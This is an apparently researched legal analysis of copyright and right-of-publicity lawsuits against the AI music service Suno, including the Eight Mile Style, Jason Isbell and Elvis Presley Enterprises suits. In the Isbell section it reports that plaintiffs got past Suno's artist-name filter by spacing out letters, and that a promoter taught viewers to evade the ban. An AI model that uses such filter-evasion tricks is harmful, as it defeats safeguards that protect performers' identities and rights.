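Koda also asked the city court to refer the case to a high court because it raises fundamental questions about AI training, according to Wieduwilt in *Denmark's Koda sues Suno for copying Aqua's "Barbie Girl" and other hits*. Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker* listed the case as still pending in June 2026. The Danish court does not have to follow the Munich ruling, but both courts apply the same EU rules on copying, so a decision in *Like Company* could affect both cases.

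### How far the reasoning applies in the United States

No US court has to follow the Munich ruling. An American judge might still accept that a model can be a copy, because US law also counts an object as a copy if people can perceive the work from it with the help of a machine. But a judge who found the same copying would still have to weigh the four fair-use factors. German law has no general fair-use defence, so once the Munich court had found copying in Germany, Suno needed a specific exception.

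That judge could also separate training from outputs more sharply than the Munich court did. Suno might have a fair-use defence for training on a song but still be liable for a track that copied the song's melody. The Munich reasoning is therefore more useful to the owner of a composition than to Universal and Sony, whose claims do not cover outputs.

American courts may also take a different view of who makes an infringing output. In *Perfect 10 v. Giganews* (2017), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a company directly infringes copyright only if it is the direct cause of the copying. Suno could argue that the user causes the copying by entering a song's lyrics. The plaintiff could reply, as GEMA did, that the tune comes from the model, not the user.

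GEMA's test may now be harder to repeat. Suno told the Munich court that it had introduced filters that reliably block copyrighted lyrics, while GEMA said the filters were not in place when it sued. A copyright owner who did not test the older models in time may, like Tony Justice, have to rely on Suno's records.

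## Eight Mile Style's suit over Eminem's compositions

Eight Mile Style owns songs rather than recordings, so it can sue over copied lyrics and melodies. Universal and Sony cannot do so with their recordings alone. Eight Mile Style's suit, filed on 6 November 2026, covers 269 Eminem compositions and has three counts: copyright infringement, circumvention, and removal of rights information. Eminem is not a plaintiff.

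### The publisher and Eminem

Eight Mile Style is based in Michigan, according to CBS News' *AI platform reproduced Michigan music publishers' copyrighted works without authorization, lawsuit says* (2026). The company grew out of Eminem's early work with the producers Mark and Jeff Bass, and Jeff Bass co-wrote "Lose Yourself". Martin Affiliated is a related company run by Joel Martin, Eight Mile Style's manager. According to Sportskeeda, the catalogue covers songs published between 1995 and 2005, which includes Eminem's biggest early hits but not his later albums.

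The Express Tribune's *Elvis Presley rights holders and Eminem’s publisher sue AI music generator Suno* (2026) reports that Eight Mile Style is suing over compositions it controls. Headlines often call the company "Eminem's publisher", which can make the suit sound like his own. Eminem wrote or co-wrote the compositions, and songwriters usually keep a share of the royalties after assigning their copyrights. Whether he would receive part of any award depends on his contracts.

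The publisher has sued larger technology companies before. In August 2019 it sued Spotify in Nashville over 243 songs and also challenged the constitutionality of a new music licensing law, according to Feldberg (2019), in *Eminem’s Publisher Sues Spotify For Copyright Infringement*. Judge Aleta Trauger ruled for Spotify in 2024. She found that Spotify had lacked a valid licence, but that Eight Mile Style could not collect damages because it had knowingly let the streaming continue. Suno would struggle to use that ruling, because it never paid the publisher royalties and had no reason to think the publisher had agreed.

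Eight Mile Style sued Meta in Michigan on 30 May 2025, again over 243 songs. It asked for $150,000 per song per platform, according to Hypebeast's *Eminem's Music Publishing Company Sues Meta for Unauthorized Use of Music*. That comes to about $109 million across Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta called the publisher "notoriously litigious" and complained that it had given specifics for only two of the songs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Moves to Toss ‘Litigious’ Eminem Publisher’s Copyright Case* (2025).

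In June 2026, Judge Brandy McMillion let Eight Mile Style's claim of direct infringement against Meta proceed. Bloomberg Law's *Eminem Publisher Advances Core Copyright Claims Against Meta* (2026) reports that the publisher had accused Meta of storing copies of the songs in its own music libraries. The judge dismissed three other claims, which tried to hold Meta responsible for infringement by others (Williams, 2026, *Eminem Publisher Scores Key Court Win, Meta Case Continues*). The surviving claim is closer than the dismissed ones to the training claim against Suno, because both concern copies that the defendant allegedly made itself.

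### Three counts and $47.7 million

The table shows the maximum that Eight Mile Style could recover if it won a full award on every count for every song.

| Count | What the publisher alleges | Maximum per song | Maximum for 269 songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infringement | Suno copied the songs for training and reproduced parts of them in outputs | $150,000 | $40,350,000 |
| Circumvention | Suno bypassed technical locks to obtain audio | $2,500 | $672,500 |
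| Removal of rights information | Suno stripped out data identifying the songs | $25,000 | $6,725,000 |
| Total | | $177,500 | $47,747,500 |

This total closely matches the $47.7 million in Klein's *Eight Mile Style Adds 108 Tracks to Suno Suit, Calls Denials 'False'* (2026). Klein gives only the total, so the calculation method here is an inference, but the lower figures in other reports also fit it. The Source's *Eminem's Publisher Sues AI Platform Suno for Over $40 Million* (2026) put the claim at more than $40.35 million, which is the amount for the infringement count alone.

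*엘비스 측 “수노 이름 차단은 명백한 허위”…가사에 이름만 넣어도 목소리 복제된다* (송, 2026) cites AllHipHop for a third figure of about $41 million, which includes $672,000 for removing rights information. That sum is almost exactly 269 times $2,500, the maximum for circumvention but only the minimum for a rights-information violation. AllHipHop probably assigned the circumvention figure to the wrong count and left out the $6.7 million.

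The award could be much smaller. If the publisher won on all three counts but the court awarded the ordinary minimum on each, it would receive $750, $200 and $2,500 per song, or $928,050 in total. Law360 described the two November suits as seeking hundreds of millions of dollars, so the Presley suit must account for most of that amount.

Eight Mile Style can bring the infringement count without owning Eminem's recordings, because anyone who copies a file of "Lose Yourself" copies both the recording and the composition. Suno can defend the training copies as fair use, as it does against the labels, but section 114(b) does not protect outputs that copy lyrics or a melody.

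Ownership may still complicate the claims over some songs. "Stan", for example, includes part of Dido's "Thank You", which has its own writers. In the US, a co-owner can sue without the others, but Suno may look for a co-owner who has already granted it a license. BMG might represent another writer's share of one of the 269 songs.

The circumvention count is harder for a publisher than for a label. When Suno objects that any lock belonged to YouTube, the labels can at least reply that they uploaded their own recordings. Eight Mile Style neither owns the recordings nor normally uploads them, so its connection to the lock is weaker. However, section 1201 protects access to any copyrighted work, including a song contained in someone else's recording. The publisher will have to explain how the bypass injured it, for instance by letting Suno take music that Suno would otherwise have needed a licence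 to use.

To win its rights information claim under section 1202(b), the publisher must prove that Suno removed the information intentionally and knew or had reason to know that this would help or hide infringement. On YouTube, a song's title and credits usually appear on the page rather than in the audio stream, so Suno could argue that a program that downloads only the audio removes nothing. The claim would be stronger if Suno had received files with the writers' or publishers' names embedded and then deleted those names while preparing its training data.

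This count may also depend on fair use. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria rejected the plaintiffs' claim over the removal of rights information after deciding that Meta's training was fair use. He reasoned that removing the information could not have concealed an infringement if the copying was lawful. Suno will probably make the same argument.

### The evidence in the two November complaints

The same lawyers represent Eight Mile Style and the Presley rights holders. 송 names them as Richard Busch, Mark Block, David Niemierzycki and Andrew Davis. The two complaints draw on similar evidence: outputs from Suno's service, allegedly leaked source code, and the company's own statements.

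The most striking example in the Eight Mile Style complaint is a track that repeats the lyrics of "Lose Yourself" word for word. The Source reports that a prompt produced the track but does not give the wording. If the prompt contained no lyrics, the track is strong evidence of copying, because nobody reproduces a full rap lyric by chance. Lyrics also make up a large part of what copyright protects in a rap composition.

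But if the testers typed in the lyrics, the track is much weaker evidence about training. GEMA's testers typed in the lyrics, and GEMA made no claim over the words. Suno could argue that the user supplied the text and its model only performed it. The publisher could still object that Suno turned the lyrics into a new recording without a licence, but it would have to show that Suno, rather than the user, caused the copying.

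A verbatim lyric might also come from a text model rather than the model that makes the audio. Suno can write lyrics for users who do not supply their own, and a text model could have memorised "Lose Yourself" without training on any audio. That would make the output weaker proof that Suno trained on the recording, though it would not excuse the output.

The complaint includes other tracks that imitate Eminem's flow, cadence and production style. They suggest that his recordings were in the training data, but on their own they do not show that Suno copied a protected part of any composition, since anyone may rap in a similar style. They also do not show which songs were in the training data, because a model could have learned Eminem's delivery from albums that Eight Mile Style does not own.

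The plaintiffs reportedly also rely on leaked source code that they say comes from Suno. Code could be better evidence of where the company obtained its data than outputs are. It might show which websites a program visited, what tool it used to bypass technical protections, and whether it deleted the fields containing writers' names. Those details are directly relevant to the circumvention and rights-information counts, which outputs can hardly prove.

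According to The Source, Eight Mile Style accuses Suno of taking tracks and lyrics from YouTube Music, Deezer and Genius. Suno has admitted using YouTube audio, but the list goes further. Each service raises a different question:

- **YouTube Music** leads back to the unsettled argument about YouTube's rolling cipher.
- **Deezer** sells subscriptions and encrypts the audio it streams. Copying from it could be a clearer case of circumvention, and would sit badly with Suno's statement in 2024 that it had respected paywalls.
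- **Genius** publishes lyrics on open web pages. Copying them could infringe the compositions even if Suno bypassed no lock.

Even if the code is genuine, it can show only what a program was able to do, not that Suno ran it on all 269 songs. To prove that, the publisher needs download logs, the training files or an expert comparison like the one the labels carried out with Audible Magic. The publisher must also prove that the code is authentic. American civil courts do not generally exclude a document just because an outsider leaked it, though a judge may act against a party who helped to obtain it unlawfully.

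The leak may matter most if Suno moves to dismiss the case, because an allegation that names a website or tool is more plausible than a general accusation of scraping. If the case continues, the publisher can ask Suno for the original code and would no longer need the leaked copy.

A court can normally admit a company's statements against it, and Suno has made several that help the plaintiffs. In 2024 it said its training data included essentially all music files of reasonable quality on the open internet. Those files would almost certainly include "Lose Yourself" and "The Real Slim Shady". It is less certain that they included obscure album tracks, and the publisher needs to prove copying for each song if it wants 269 separate awards.

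Suno's admission that it used YT-DLP helps to show how it obtained some of the audio, but Suno made that admission in cases about other plaintiffs' music. Suno did not concede in either statement that an output copied one of these songs.

### Suno's response and the 108 added tracks

In response to the November suits, Suno said publicly that it blocks artists' names and screens uploaded audio and lyrics. This response concerns only what its service produces now and does not address the claim that Suno copied the songs for training.

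Eight Mile Style accepts that Suno blocks direct requests for Eminem but says users can get a similar result by describing his style, according to The Source. The Presley complaint calls Suno's claim that it blocks artists' names plainly false and alleges that lyrics containing the name "Elvis" still produced an imitation in October 2026, as 송 reported. *Suno fait l'objet de deux nouvelles plaintes pour des imitations présumées* (Loupia, 2026) also contrasts Suno's refusal of artists' names with the imitations that both plaintiffs say they obtained.

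Both accounts of the filter could be true. A filter might catch an artist's name in the box for describing a song's style but miss it in the box for lyrics. It would then stop the most obvious requests but still let a determined user through. Whether the lyric filter works matters more to Eight Mile Style, because a user who asks for "Detroit rap" and receives new words has not obtained a copy of "Lose Yourself", even if the voice sounds familiar.

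Later in November, Eight Mile Style amended its complaint to add 108 tracks and called Suno's denials "false". Klein describes the tracks as songs that Suno used for training, but Zazoom's *La battaglia legale degli editori di Eminem contro Suno continua* (2026), summarising an article in Metropolitan Magazine, says Suno generated them using lyrics or musical elements from 26 protected works.

The second description is almost certainly right. If the publisher had added 108 compositions, it would be suing over 377, and the same method would give a maximum of about $66.9 million. But Klein reports that the amount stayed at $47.7 million. Adding outputs would not change the amount, because the publisher can recover only one infringement award per song. The 108 outputs average about four for each of the 26 songs.

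The amendment adds specific outputs to compare with specific songs, which Tony Justice's suit lacks. More than a hundred examples from 26 songs are also harder to dismiss as a rare filter failure than one verbatim lyric would be. The court will still need to know how many attempts the testers made, what they typed, and which version of the model responded. Tracks from v6 would help the publisher most if it wants an order against Suno's current product, while tracks from the retired models would mainly support damages.

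If the publisher's investigators generated the tracks, Suno may also argue that the owner of the songs authorised those copies. Examples that ordinary users had already made and shared would avoid that objection.

The 108 tracks make it more likely that Suno collected the whole catalogue, especially when combined with its statement about copying nearly all the music online. But they do not directly prove infringement of the other 243 compositions, and the publisher will probably need the training files to do so.

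### A stolen voice without a voice claim

Klein notes that the amended complaint accuses Suno of stealing Eminem's voice and likeness but contains no count for either. The likely reason is that Eight Mile Style does not own the rights to them. Eminem has not joined the suit, and nothing reported about it suggests he has transferred his voice rights to the publisher.

*Midler v. Ford* (1988) shows that the rights to a song are separate from the rights to a singer's voice. Ford's advertising agency had the copyright owner's permission to use the song "Do You Want to Dance" and hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler's version. The federal appeals court that covers California held that Midler could still sue over her voice. The song's owner could not license her voice, and by the same logic a song's owner normally cannot sue over a singer's voice.

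A convincing imitation of Eminem can still serve as evidence. It suggests that Suno trained its model on his recordings, which contain the publisher's songs. It may also help persuade a court or jury that Suno's tracks compete with the originals, which bears on fair use. But a judge may tell jurors not to award damages for a voice the plaintiff does not own, and could exclude some of the material if it seemed more likely to distract jurors than to help them.

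A claim over Eminem's voice would also have let Suno argue that federal copyright law overrides the claim, as it sometimes does when a state claim amounts to an objection to copying a work. Eight Mile Style avoids this dispute by suing only under federal law.

### Why California, and could the case move?

Eight Mile Style filed in the Northern District of California, although it is in Michigan and its lead lawyers are in Nashville. Suno is based in Massachusetts, where Judge Saylor has handled the labels' cases since 2024. At least two of Eight Mile Style's lawyers appear to have used the California court earlier, in *Gerencia 360 Music, Inc. v. Suno, Inc.* (2026). That complaint lists Davis and Niemierzycki of the Nashville firm Adams & Reese, with a San Francisco firm as local counsel, and also names the data-collection company Bright Data as a defendant. If Suno's cases share enough facts,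 the California court can assign them to one judge.

The plaintiffs do not appear to have explained their choice of court publicly. Nashville would have been more convenient for the lawyers, but Suno could have cited the Tennessee ruling on jurisdiction that it is already using in the Illinois case. That ruling came in *Concord v. Anthropic*, which moved to the Northern District of California. *Concord* is the closest American case to Eight Mile Style's argument about lyrics, although judges in the district do not have to follow one another's rulings.

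California is also a better place for the plaintiffs to argue jurisdiction. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the federal appeals court for the region held that an online company can be sued in California over conduct aimed at people there, even if it treats customers in every state alike. Suno's objection to the Illinois suit would therefore be weaker in California, where the plaintiffs can point to Suno's customers and to the audio it took from YouTube, a Californian company.

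The region's law on circumvention is more mixed. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), the appeals court held that a plaintiff need not prove that bypassing an access control led to copyright infringement. A magistrate judge in the Northern District has since let a claim over YouTube's rolling cipher proceed in *Cordova v. Huneault*, a dispute between two YouTube creators. But the appeals court also said in *MDY* that a measure does not control access to material that people can reach without going through it. Suno could use that point if YT-DLP obtains files by a route that YouTube leaves open.

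The plaintiffs also take a risk on fair use. *Sega v. Accolade*, one of Suno's main authorities, is a Ninth Circuit decision, so a California judge must follow it or explain why it does not apply, while Saylor may disregard it. *Perfect 10 v. Giganews*, which could help Suno blame users for infringing outputs, is also binding in California.

Suno could ask the court to transfer the case to Massachusetts under 28 U.S.C. 1404(a). A judge would consider the convenience of the parties and witnesses, the location of the evidence and the interests of justice. Most of Suno's engineers and records are presumably in Massachusetts, and Saylor already knows the technology. A plaintiff's choice of court also carries less weight when the plaintiff is based elsewhere.

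The best reason to keep the case in California is that YouTube's engineers may be important witnesses on the rolling cipher, and a federal court can generally compel a witness to attend a trial only within 100 miles of where that person lives or works. But their testimony would matter to only one of the three counts, the one with the least money at stake. On balance, Suno has a good chance of a transfer if it asks for one, as it has already done in Illinois, though judges have wide discretion.

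After a transfer, the new court would normally follow its own circuit's rulings on federal law, so neither *MDY*, which helps Eight Mile Style, nor *Sega*, which hurts it, would be binding.

Alternatively, Suno could ask the California court to stay the case until Saylor rules on fair use, as it has asked Saylor to do in the labels' second suit. The California judge would weigh the work a stay might save against the harm to the publisher. Since Saylor is unlikely to rule before the autumn of 2027, the delay could last a year or more.

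Eight Mile Style has a better answer to such a request than the labels do, because the first Massachusetts case does not include its songs and the labels there make no claim over outputs. A ruling that training on recordings was fair use would not settle whether Suno may generate the lyrics of "Lose Yourself". The judge could therefore pause the dispute over training and let the parties gather evidence about outputs.

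The publisher could also benefit from waiting. It is not a party to the labels' case, so a ruling for Suno would not bind it. But if Suno lost, the publisher could try to stop Suno from contesting the same issue again. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), though judges can refuse when it would be unfair. Suno would argue that copying a song raises different issues from copying a recording.

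## Jason Isbell and other musicians' suit over identity

Performers can sue over imitations of their own voices even where a publisher like Eight Mile Style cannot. On 31 August 2026, four musicians filed a proposed class action against Suno in Boston. The suit has 17 counts under the laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico, and no copyright claim. The plaintiffs are Jason Isbell, an Americana singer-songwriter from Alabama who lives in Tennessee; David Lowery, the singer of Cracker and Camper Van Beethoven, who led an earlier class action against Spotify over unpaid royalties; Guy Forsyth, a Texas blues musician; and Eduardo Calle, a Florida saxophonist who has played on more than 1,700 albums.

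### From a musician's name to a song

In *Isbell v. Suno, Inc* (2026), the musicians allege that Suno "indexes" performers by name, in five steps:

1. Suno collected recordings together with the text attached to them, including performers' names.
2. One part of its system compressed the audio into numerical codes, called tokens, that preserve details such as a singer's timbre and phrasing.
3. A second part trained on the tokens and the text together, and so linked each name to the sound of that person's performances.
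4. When a user types the name, the model generates a new song from what it has linked to it.
5. Suno earns subscription fees from people who want such songs.

The musicians acknowledge that Suno's exact process is not public and rely partly on how comparable systems work. Suno says it deliberately does not use artists' names as a category of training data. If so, the third step is in doubt, though a name could still reach the model through other text, such as a video's title.

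The musicians' main evidence is what Suno produced when they typed in artists' names. According to Music Business Worldwide, "jason isbell" produced an Americana song called "Paper Bell", which the musicians say imitated his clear voice and country twang. "Ed Calle" produced Latin jazz and a picture of a saxophone in the shadow of palm trees. Suno says it blocks artists' names, but the musicians got past the filter by putting spaces between the letters. "T o m w a i t s" produced a gravelly blues singer, and "m i c h a e l j a c k s o n" produced a dance track called "Glovebox Moonwalk" with a picture of a white glove.

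The glove is good evidence that the system matched the letters to Jackson. But a glove isn't audible on a recording, so at least that part of the response probably came from a model that had learned about Jackson from text. Such a model could also turn "Jason Isbell" into "Americana, fingerpicked guitar, male vocals" and pass only those words to the model that makes the audio. In that case, the examples would show that Suno's service responds to names, but not that it had learned anyone's voice.

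A listening test could help separate these explanations. Researchers could generate some tracks from Isbell's name and others from a matching description without it, then ask people who know his singing to pick out the tracks made with his name. If they did no better than chance, the name probably adds little beyond genre. The musicians report no such comparison.

The musicians say they do not claim to own any genre, style or musical idea, and do not object to every use of a name in a search. A streaming service uses Isbell's name to lead listeners to his records, but the musicians say Suno uses it to make a substitute for those records.

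### What the state laws require

The table shows the claims under Illinois, California and New York law. The other 12 counts are based on similar laws elsewhere, including the Tennessee statute that the ELVIS Act amended.

| Law | What the musicians must prove | Whom they want to represent |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois Right of Publicity Act | Suno used something that identifies them, for a commercial purpose and without written consent | Illinois musicians, and the heirs of dead ones |
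| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Suno collected or profited from their voiceprints without informed written consent | Living Illinois musicians |
| California common law | Suno used their identity to its advantage, without consent, and injured them | California musicians |
| New York Civil Rights Law, section 51 | Suno used their name, picture, likeness or voice in New York for advertising or trade, without written consent | Living musicians whose names worked as prompts in New York |
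| New York Civil Rights Law, section 50-f | Suno knowingly used a dead performer's identity to sell something, or made an unauthorised digital replica | Estates of New York musicians who died on or after 29 May 2021 |

The use of a musician's name is easier to prove than the imitation of their sound, because a judge could find that Suno used the name without deciding whether the music resembled the musician's. Suno's service titled some of the tracks "Guy Forsyth" and "Ed Calle", and paying users may sell what they generate. Suno can reply that the user typed the name and chose what to do with the track. The musicians answer that before any user typed a name, Suno had built a system that responds to names.

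New York gives people one year to sue under section 51. This may be why the musicians stress that Suno trained or substantially retrained v5, released in September 2025, and v5.5, released in March 2026. Both releases fall within a year of their suit.

### When an imitation becomes a use of someone's identity

*Midler v. Ford* (1988) is the leading case on imitated voices. After Bette Midler's agent turned down a Ford commercial, Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. The appeals court held that a company commits a wrong under California law if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product, though the court did not forbid every imitation.

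Suno's case differs on at least two of these points. Ford's agency chose one singer to imitate, while Suno trained a general model on millions of recordings. The imitation of Midler advertised a car, but a Suno track is itself the product. Calle faces a further difficulty because he plays the saxophone, and *Midler* concerned a singer's voice.

In a test much closer to *Midler*, the musicians typed "The Chicks", the name of a country trio, saved the voices from the resulting track, and had them sing Ford's old jingle, "Have you driven a Ford lately". If a car dealer broadcast a convincing version, The Chicks could probably sue the dealer. It is less clear whether they could also sue Suno for supplying the voices.

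Tom Waits won a similar case against the snack company Frito-Lay in 1992, and the trial judge's instructions help distinguish copying a singer's voice from copying a style. Waits could win only if people who knew his voice believed he was the singer, not if the advertisement merely reminded them of him. Many of Suno's tracks would not meet that standard, and the musicians themselves concede that some do not match "the true talent" they evoke.

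They therefore rely on *White v. Samsung* (1992), which takes a broader view of identity. Samsung had advertised its products with a robot in a wig, gown and jewellery, standing beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*. Nobody could mistake the robot for Vanna White, the programme's hostess, but the appeals court let her sue because the details together pointed to her. The musicians say that Suno's song, written description and picture likewise point to them when taken together.

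But the details in Samsung's advertisement identified one person, while an acoustic guitar and a picture of a church could suggest hundreds of Americana singers. Judging by the outputs alone, "Paper Bell" looks more like an imitation of a style than a use of Isbell's identity. A name identifies a particular musician, so the musicians' case is strongest where Suno's service accepted a name or repeated it in a title or lyric.

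Visual artists faced a similar problem when they sued over Stable Diffusion, an image generator that could produce images "in the style" of named artists. Judge William Orrick largely granted the companies' motions in his 2023 *Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike*. He let the artists amend their publicity claims, but they had to explain how each company had used their names in advertising or for other commercial purposes.

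### Is training a commercial use?

The musicians also argue that Suno used their identities simply by learning from their recordings. Mehta pointed out in *Jason Isbell Sues Suno, Claiming AI Music Platform Exploits Musicians’ Identities* that no court has decided whether publicity and biometric laws apply to AI training.

The closest case concerned two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, whose voices the software company Lovo allegedly cloned and sold. People who turned out to be Lovo employees had hired them through the freelance website Fiverr, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025). In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025), Judge Oetken let the actors' New York publicity claims and contract claims proceed but dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. Isbell's lawyers cite his finding that using the voices in online tutorials and investor presentations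 could count as both advertising and trade.

The ruling helps the musicians because it treats a synthetic voice as something New York law can protect. However, Lovo made a separate clone of each actor and offered it to customers as a selectable voice, while Suno does not sell a voice labelled "Jason Isbell". The decision therefore supports a claim over a recognisable output better than a claim over training.

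Illinois's publicity law is a particular obstacle because it requires a "public use or holding out" of someone's identity, and training takes place on a company's computers, where customers can't see or hear it. The musicians reply that each time the model generates a song, Suno publicly uses every identity it learned from. By that reasoning, Suno would be publicly using Jason Isbell's identity even when a customer asked for a polka.

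The musicians have better evidence of promotion. Suno pays commissions to video creators who bring in subscribers, and one taught viewers how to get around its ban on artists' names. Another used a prompt that named Justin Bieber and played an excerpt that sounded like him. The musicians will have to show that Suno is responsible for these videos, and that promotion using Bieber's name is relevant to Suno's use of their own names.

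Under the biometric claim, Suno broke the law as soon as it made a voiceprint without consent, if it did so, even if nobody ever generated a song. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since 2024, the law has limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method. At the higher rate, damages for a class of 10,000 Illinois singers would total $50 million.

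The musicians say Suno's tokens are voiceprints because they capture pitch, breathing and the resonances of each singer's vocal tract, and because Suno stored them with the singer's name. They also point out that Suno asks its own users to consent to biometric processing before they save a voice. But the tokens encode the whole recording, including the drums, so that a computer can rebuild it. An MP3 file also preserves a singer's voice, and few people would call it a voiceprint. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California held that Illinois's law did not apply to numerical descriptions of faces that could not identify anyone. This claim could therefore depend on whether Suno's system can match an unlabelled voice to a singer.

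Both Illinois claims are also weak because they require the relevant events to have happened mainly in Illinois, while the musicians argued that the Boston court has jurisdiction because Suno directed every act they challenge from Massachusetts. They will have to persuade the judge that the Illinois singers' residence, recording sessions and losses, and Suno's customers in Illinois, matter more.

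### Why selling a recording may not sell the voice

A performer who has sold the copyright in a recording can no longer sue Suno for copying it, but keeps the rights to their name and voice unless a contract transfers or licenses those rights.

Session musicians have the most to gain from this distinction because they seldom own the recordings they play on. Calle, who has appeared on about 10,000 singles, can bring an identity claim himself, though his name may support it better than his saxophone tone, which fewer listeners could recognise.

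Isbell's lawyers cite Warner's opt-in for names and voices as evidence that Suno needs performers' consent as well as a label's licence. Complete Music Update's *Latest Suno lawsuit accuses AI company of violating the publicity rights* (2026) noted that performers might give that consent directly or through their labels. Recording contracts commonly let a label use an artist's name and picture to promote the records. A court would have to read each contract to decide whether such a clause also lets an AI company imitate the artist, and older contracts are unlikely to mention AI imitation.

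The musicians want the class to exclude only people who personally gave Suno written consent, and only for the duration and scope of that consent. Warner and BMG artists who have not given such consent could therefore remain in the class.

### Can millions of musicians sue together?

The musicians allege that Suno distilled the identities of "millions of musicians". For most states, they define the class as residents whose names Suno has accepted as prompts. This definition could be hard to apply, because a text box may accept almost any words and many people share a name. A prompt for "John Williams" could refer to the film composer or the classical guitarist.

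If performers qualify for the class simply because Suno accepts their names, the class will include people whose names had no effect on the music. If the output must also evoke the performer, someone has to test each name and judge the result, which makes the claims much harder to decide together.

The laws differ too. Florida requires direct promotion, and Ohio and Texas require that the person's identity already had commercial value. Protection after death lasts from 10 years in Tennessee, where continued commercial use can extend it, to as many as 75 in Washington. The musicians have divided the class by state. As a fallback, they propose that the judge decide shared questions, such as whether Suno extracted identities in training, and leave the rest for later.

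A single damages class with millions of members therefore seems unlikely. The Illinois biometric group is easier to manage because its members' claims involve one law, one technical process and a fixed range of damages.

### Suno's motion and the amended complaint

On 3 November 2026, Suno asked the court to dismiss the case, according to *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (Klein, 2026). Suno argued that the First Amendment protects using a musician's name as shorthand for a sound, as when a human producer asks for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe". It also said that its system replaces names with descriptions, so "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". Finally, it argued that federal copyright law overrides the musicians' claims.

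The producer comparison is fair for a request about style, but it does not settle what Suno may sell in response. California courts ask whether a work adds enough creative expression or mainly reproduces the celebrity. In *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), a state appeals court let a rock band pursue its claim over a video game in which lifelike avatars of the band's members performed songs. Under that test, a new melody and lyrics would help Suno's defense, but a close copy of the singer's voice would weaken it.

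Suno also objected that the four original plaintiffs, who lived in Tennessee, Georgia, Texas and Florida, could not sue under the laws of states where they neither lived nor represented a dead artist. On 24 November, 16 more plaintiffs joined, including the estates of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore. Houghton reported that the new living plaintiffs came from ten additional states, including Illinois, New York and California. The Chicks also joined, and Costa (2026), in *The Chicks Join Jason Isbell's Class Action Against Suno*, called them the highest-profile act to do so.

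The amended complaint also covers v6. The musicians allege that v6 still accepts their names, and that a prompt for Colón produced trombone-led salsa with his name in the lyrics. If so, training on licensed recordings has not removed the problem. Suno says its current models convert names into general musical descriptions.

Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion on 25 November because the new complaint had replaced the one Suno had challenged. She did not rule on whether the musicians' theory is sound, and Suno can move to dismiss the new complaint.

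## The Presley suit over songs and voice

Elvis Presley Enterprises sued Suno on 6 November 2026, together with music publishers, trusts and individual song owners. The company, a unit of Authentic Brands Group, manages Presley's name and image. Presley died in 1977, so a company has to bring the claim over his voice. The 51-page complaint combines claims over a singer's identity with claims over compositions.

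### The plaintiffs and what each owns

Elvis Presley Enterprises claims exclusive control of Presley's name, image, voice and likeness, according to Hetzscholdt. It sues under Tennessee law, with one count under the ELVIS Act and another under the state's common-law right of publicity. The publishing plaintiffs sue over compositions and bring the same three counts as Eight Mile Style: infringement, circumvention, and removal of rights information.

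The complaint lists 859 compositions, including some that are not Presley songs, such as Chubby Checker's "Let's Twist Again". *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (So, 2026) describes a separate group, the Raleigh plaintiffs, who control the rights to hundreds of songs. If the list includes all 274 songs from the October suit against Anthropic, the other 585 make up about two-thirds of it, and much of the copyright claim may have little to do with Presley.

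Statutory damages for 859 compositions, at the maximum for each of the three federal counts, would total about $152.5 million. Eight Mile Style's maximum of $47.7 million would bring the total for the two November suits to about $200.2 million, which is consistent with Law360's description of "hundreds of millions of dollars".

That total leaves out Presley's voice, because Tennessee's act sets no fixed sum per song or per imitation. The owner recovers its actual losses and any profits the defendant made from the unauthorised use. Those profits could be hard to trace. If one in 10,000 Suno tracks imitated Presley, for example, dividing $100 million in profits evenly among all tracks would attribute only $10,000 to the imitations. Elvis Presley Enterprises would probably recover more by claiming the licence fee Suno should have paid.

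The plaintiffs also accuse Suno of acting "intentionally, maliciously and fraudulently". Those words closely follow Tennessee's test for punitive damages, which a court can add to punish especially bad conduct.

Besides money, the plaintiffs are asking the court to stop further infringement, make Suno destroy unauthorised copies, including those in its datasets, and order a full record of its training data, according to So. The record could help them trace what went into v6, since Suno has not named the catalogues it used.

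### What the recorded examples can prove

Henderson reported that the plaintiffs submitted nearly 50 recordings that they say infringe both Presley's likeness and their copyrights. The Raleigh plaintiffs added three samples involving their own songs. According to So, the plaintiffs use the recordings to contradict Suno's statements that its service does not repeat other writers' melodies or accept prompts for particular artists.

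Vermeer (2026) reports in *Elvis Presley Enterprises Takes Suno to Court Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act* that some exhibits are videos of Suno's service producing the songs. A video that also shows the prompt can be better evidence than an audio file because the court can see what the user contributed. The plaintiffs' lawyers wrote that the tracks are "NOT examples of Elvis Presley singing" and that "hundreds to thousands more" exist.

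The lawyers describe Presley's voice in detail. Costa (2026), in *Elvis Presley Enterprises Sues Suno Over Cloned Voice Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act*, quoted their phrase "warm velvety resonance", and 송 reported that they also cite his vibrato and the way he changed his delivery within a song and between genres. These details help identify a singer but do not help a publisher, who has to show that a track copies a melody or lyric. The court will have to decide whether each recording concerns the voice, the songs or both.

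If lyrics containing the name "Elvis" did produce an imitation in October 2026, the service probably connects the name with a way of singing. *Elvis-Verwalter verklagen nun auch Suno* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs go further and accuse Suno of exploiting Presley's identity whenever users name him while making a song. That accusation is too broad, because nobody needs permission to write a lyric that mentions Elvis, as Marc Cohn's "Walking in Memphis" does.

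Suno may also argue that its model could have learned an "Elvis voice" partly from Presley's many professional imitators, some of whom have made records. This argument would weaken the tracks as evidence that Suno trained on Presley's own recordings, but it would not defeat the voice claim if listeners still thought they were hearing Presley.

### Three provisions of the ELVIS Act

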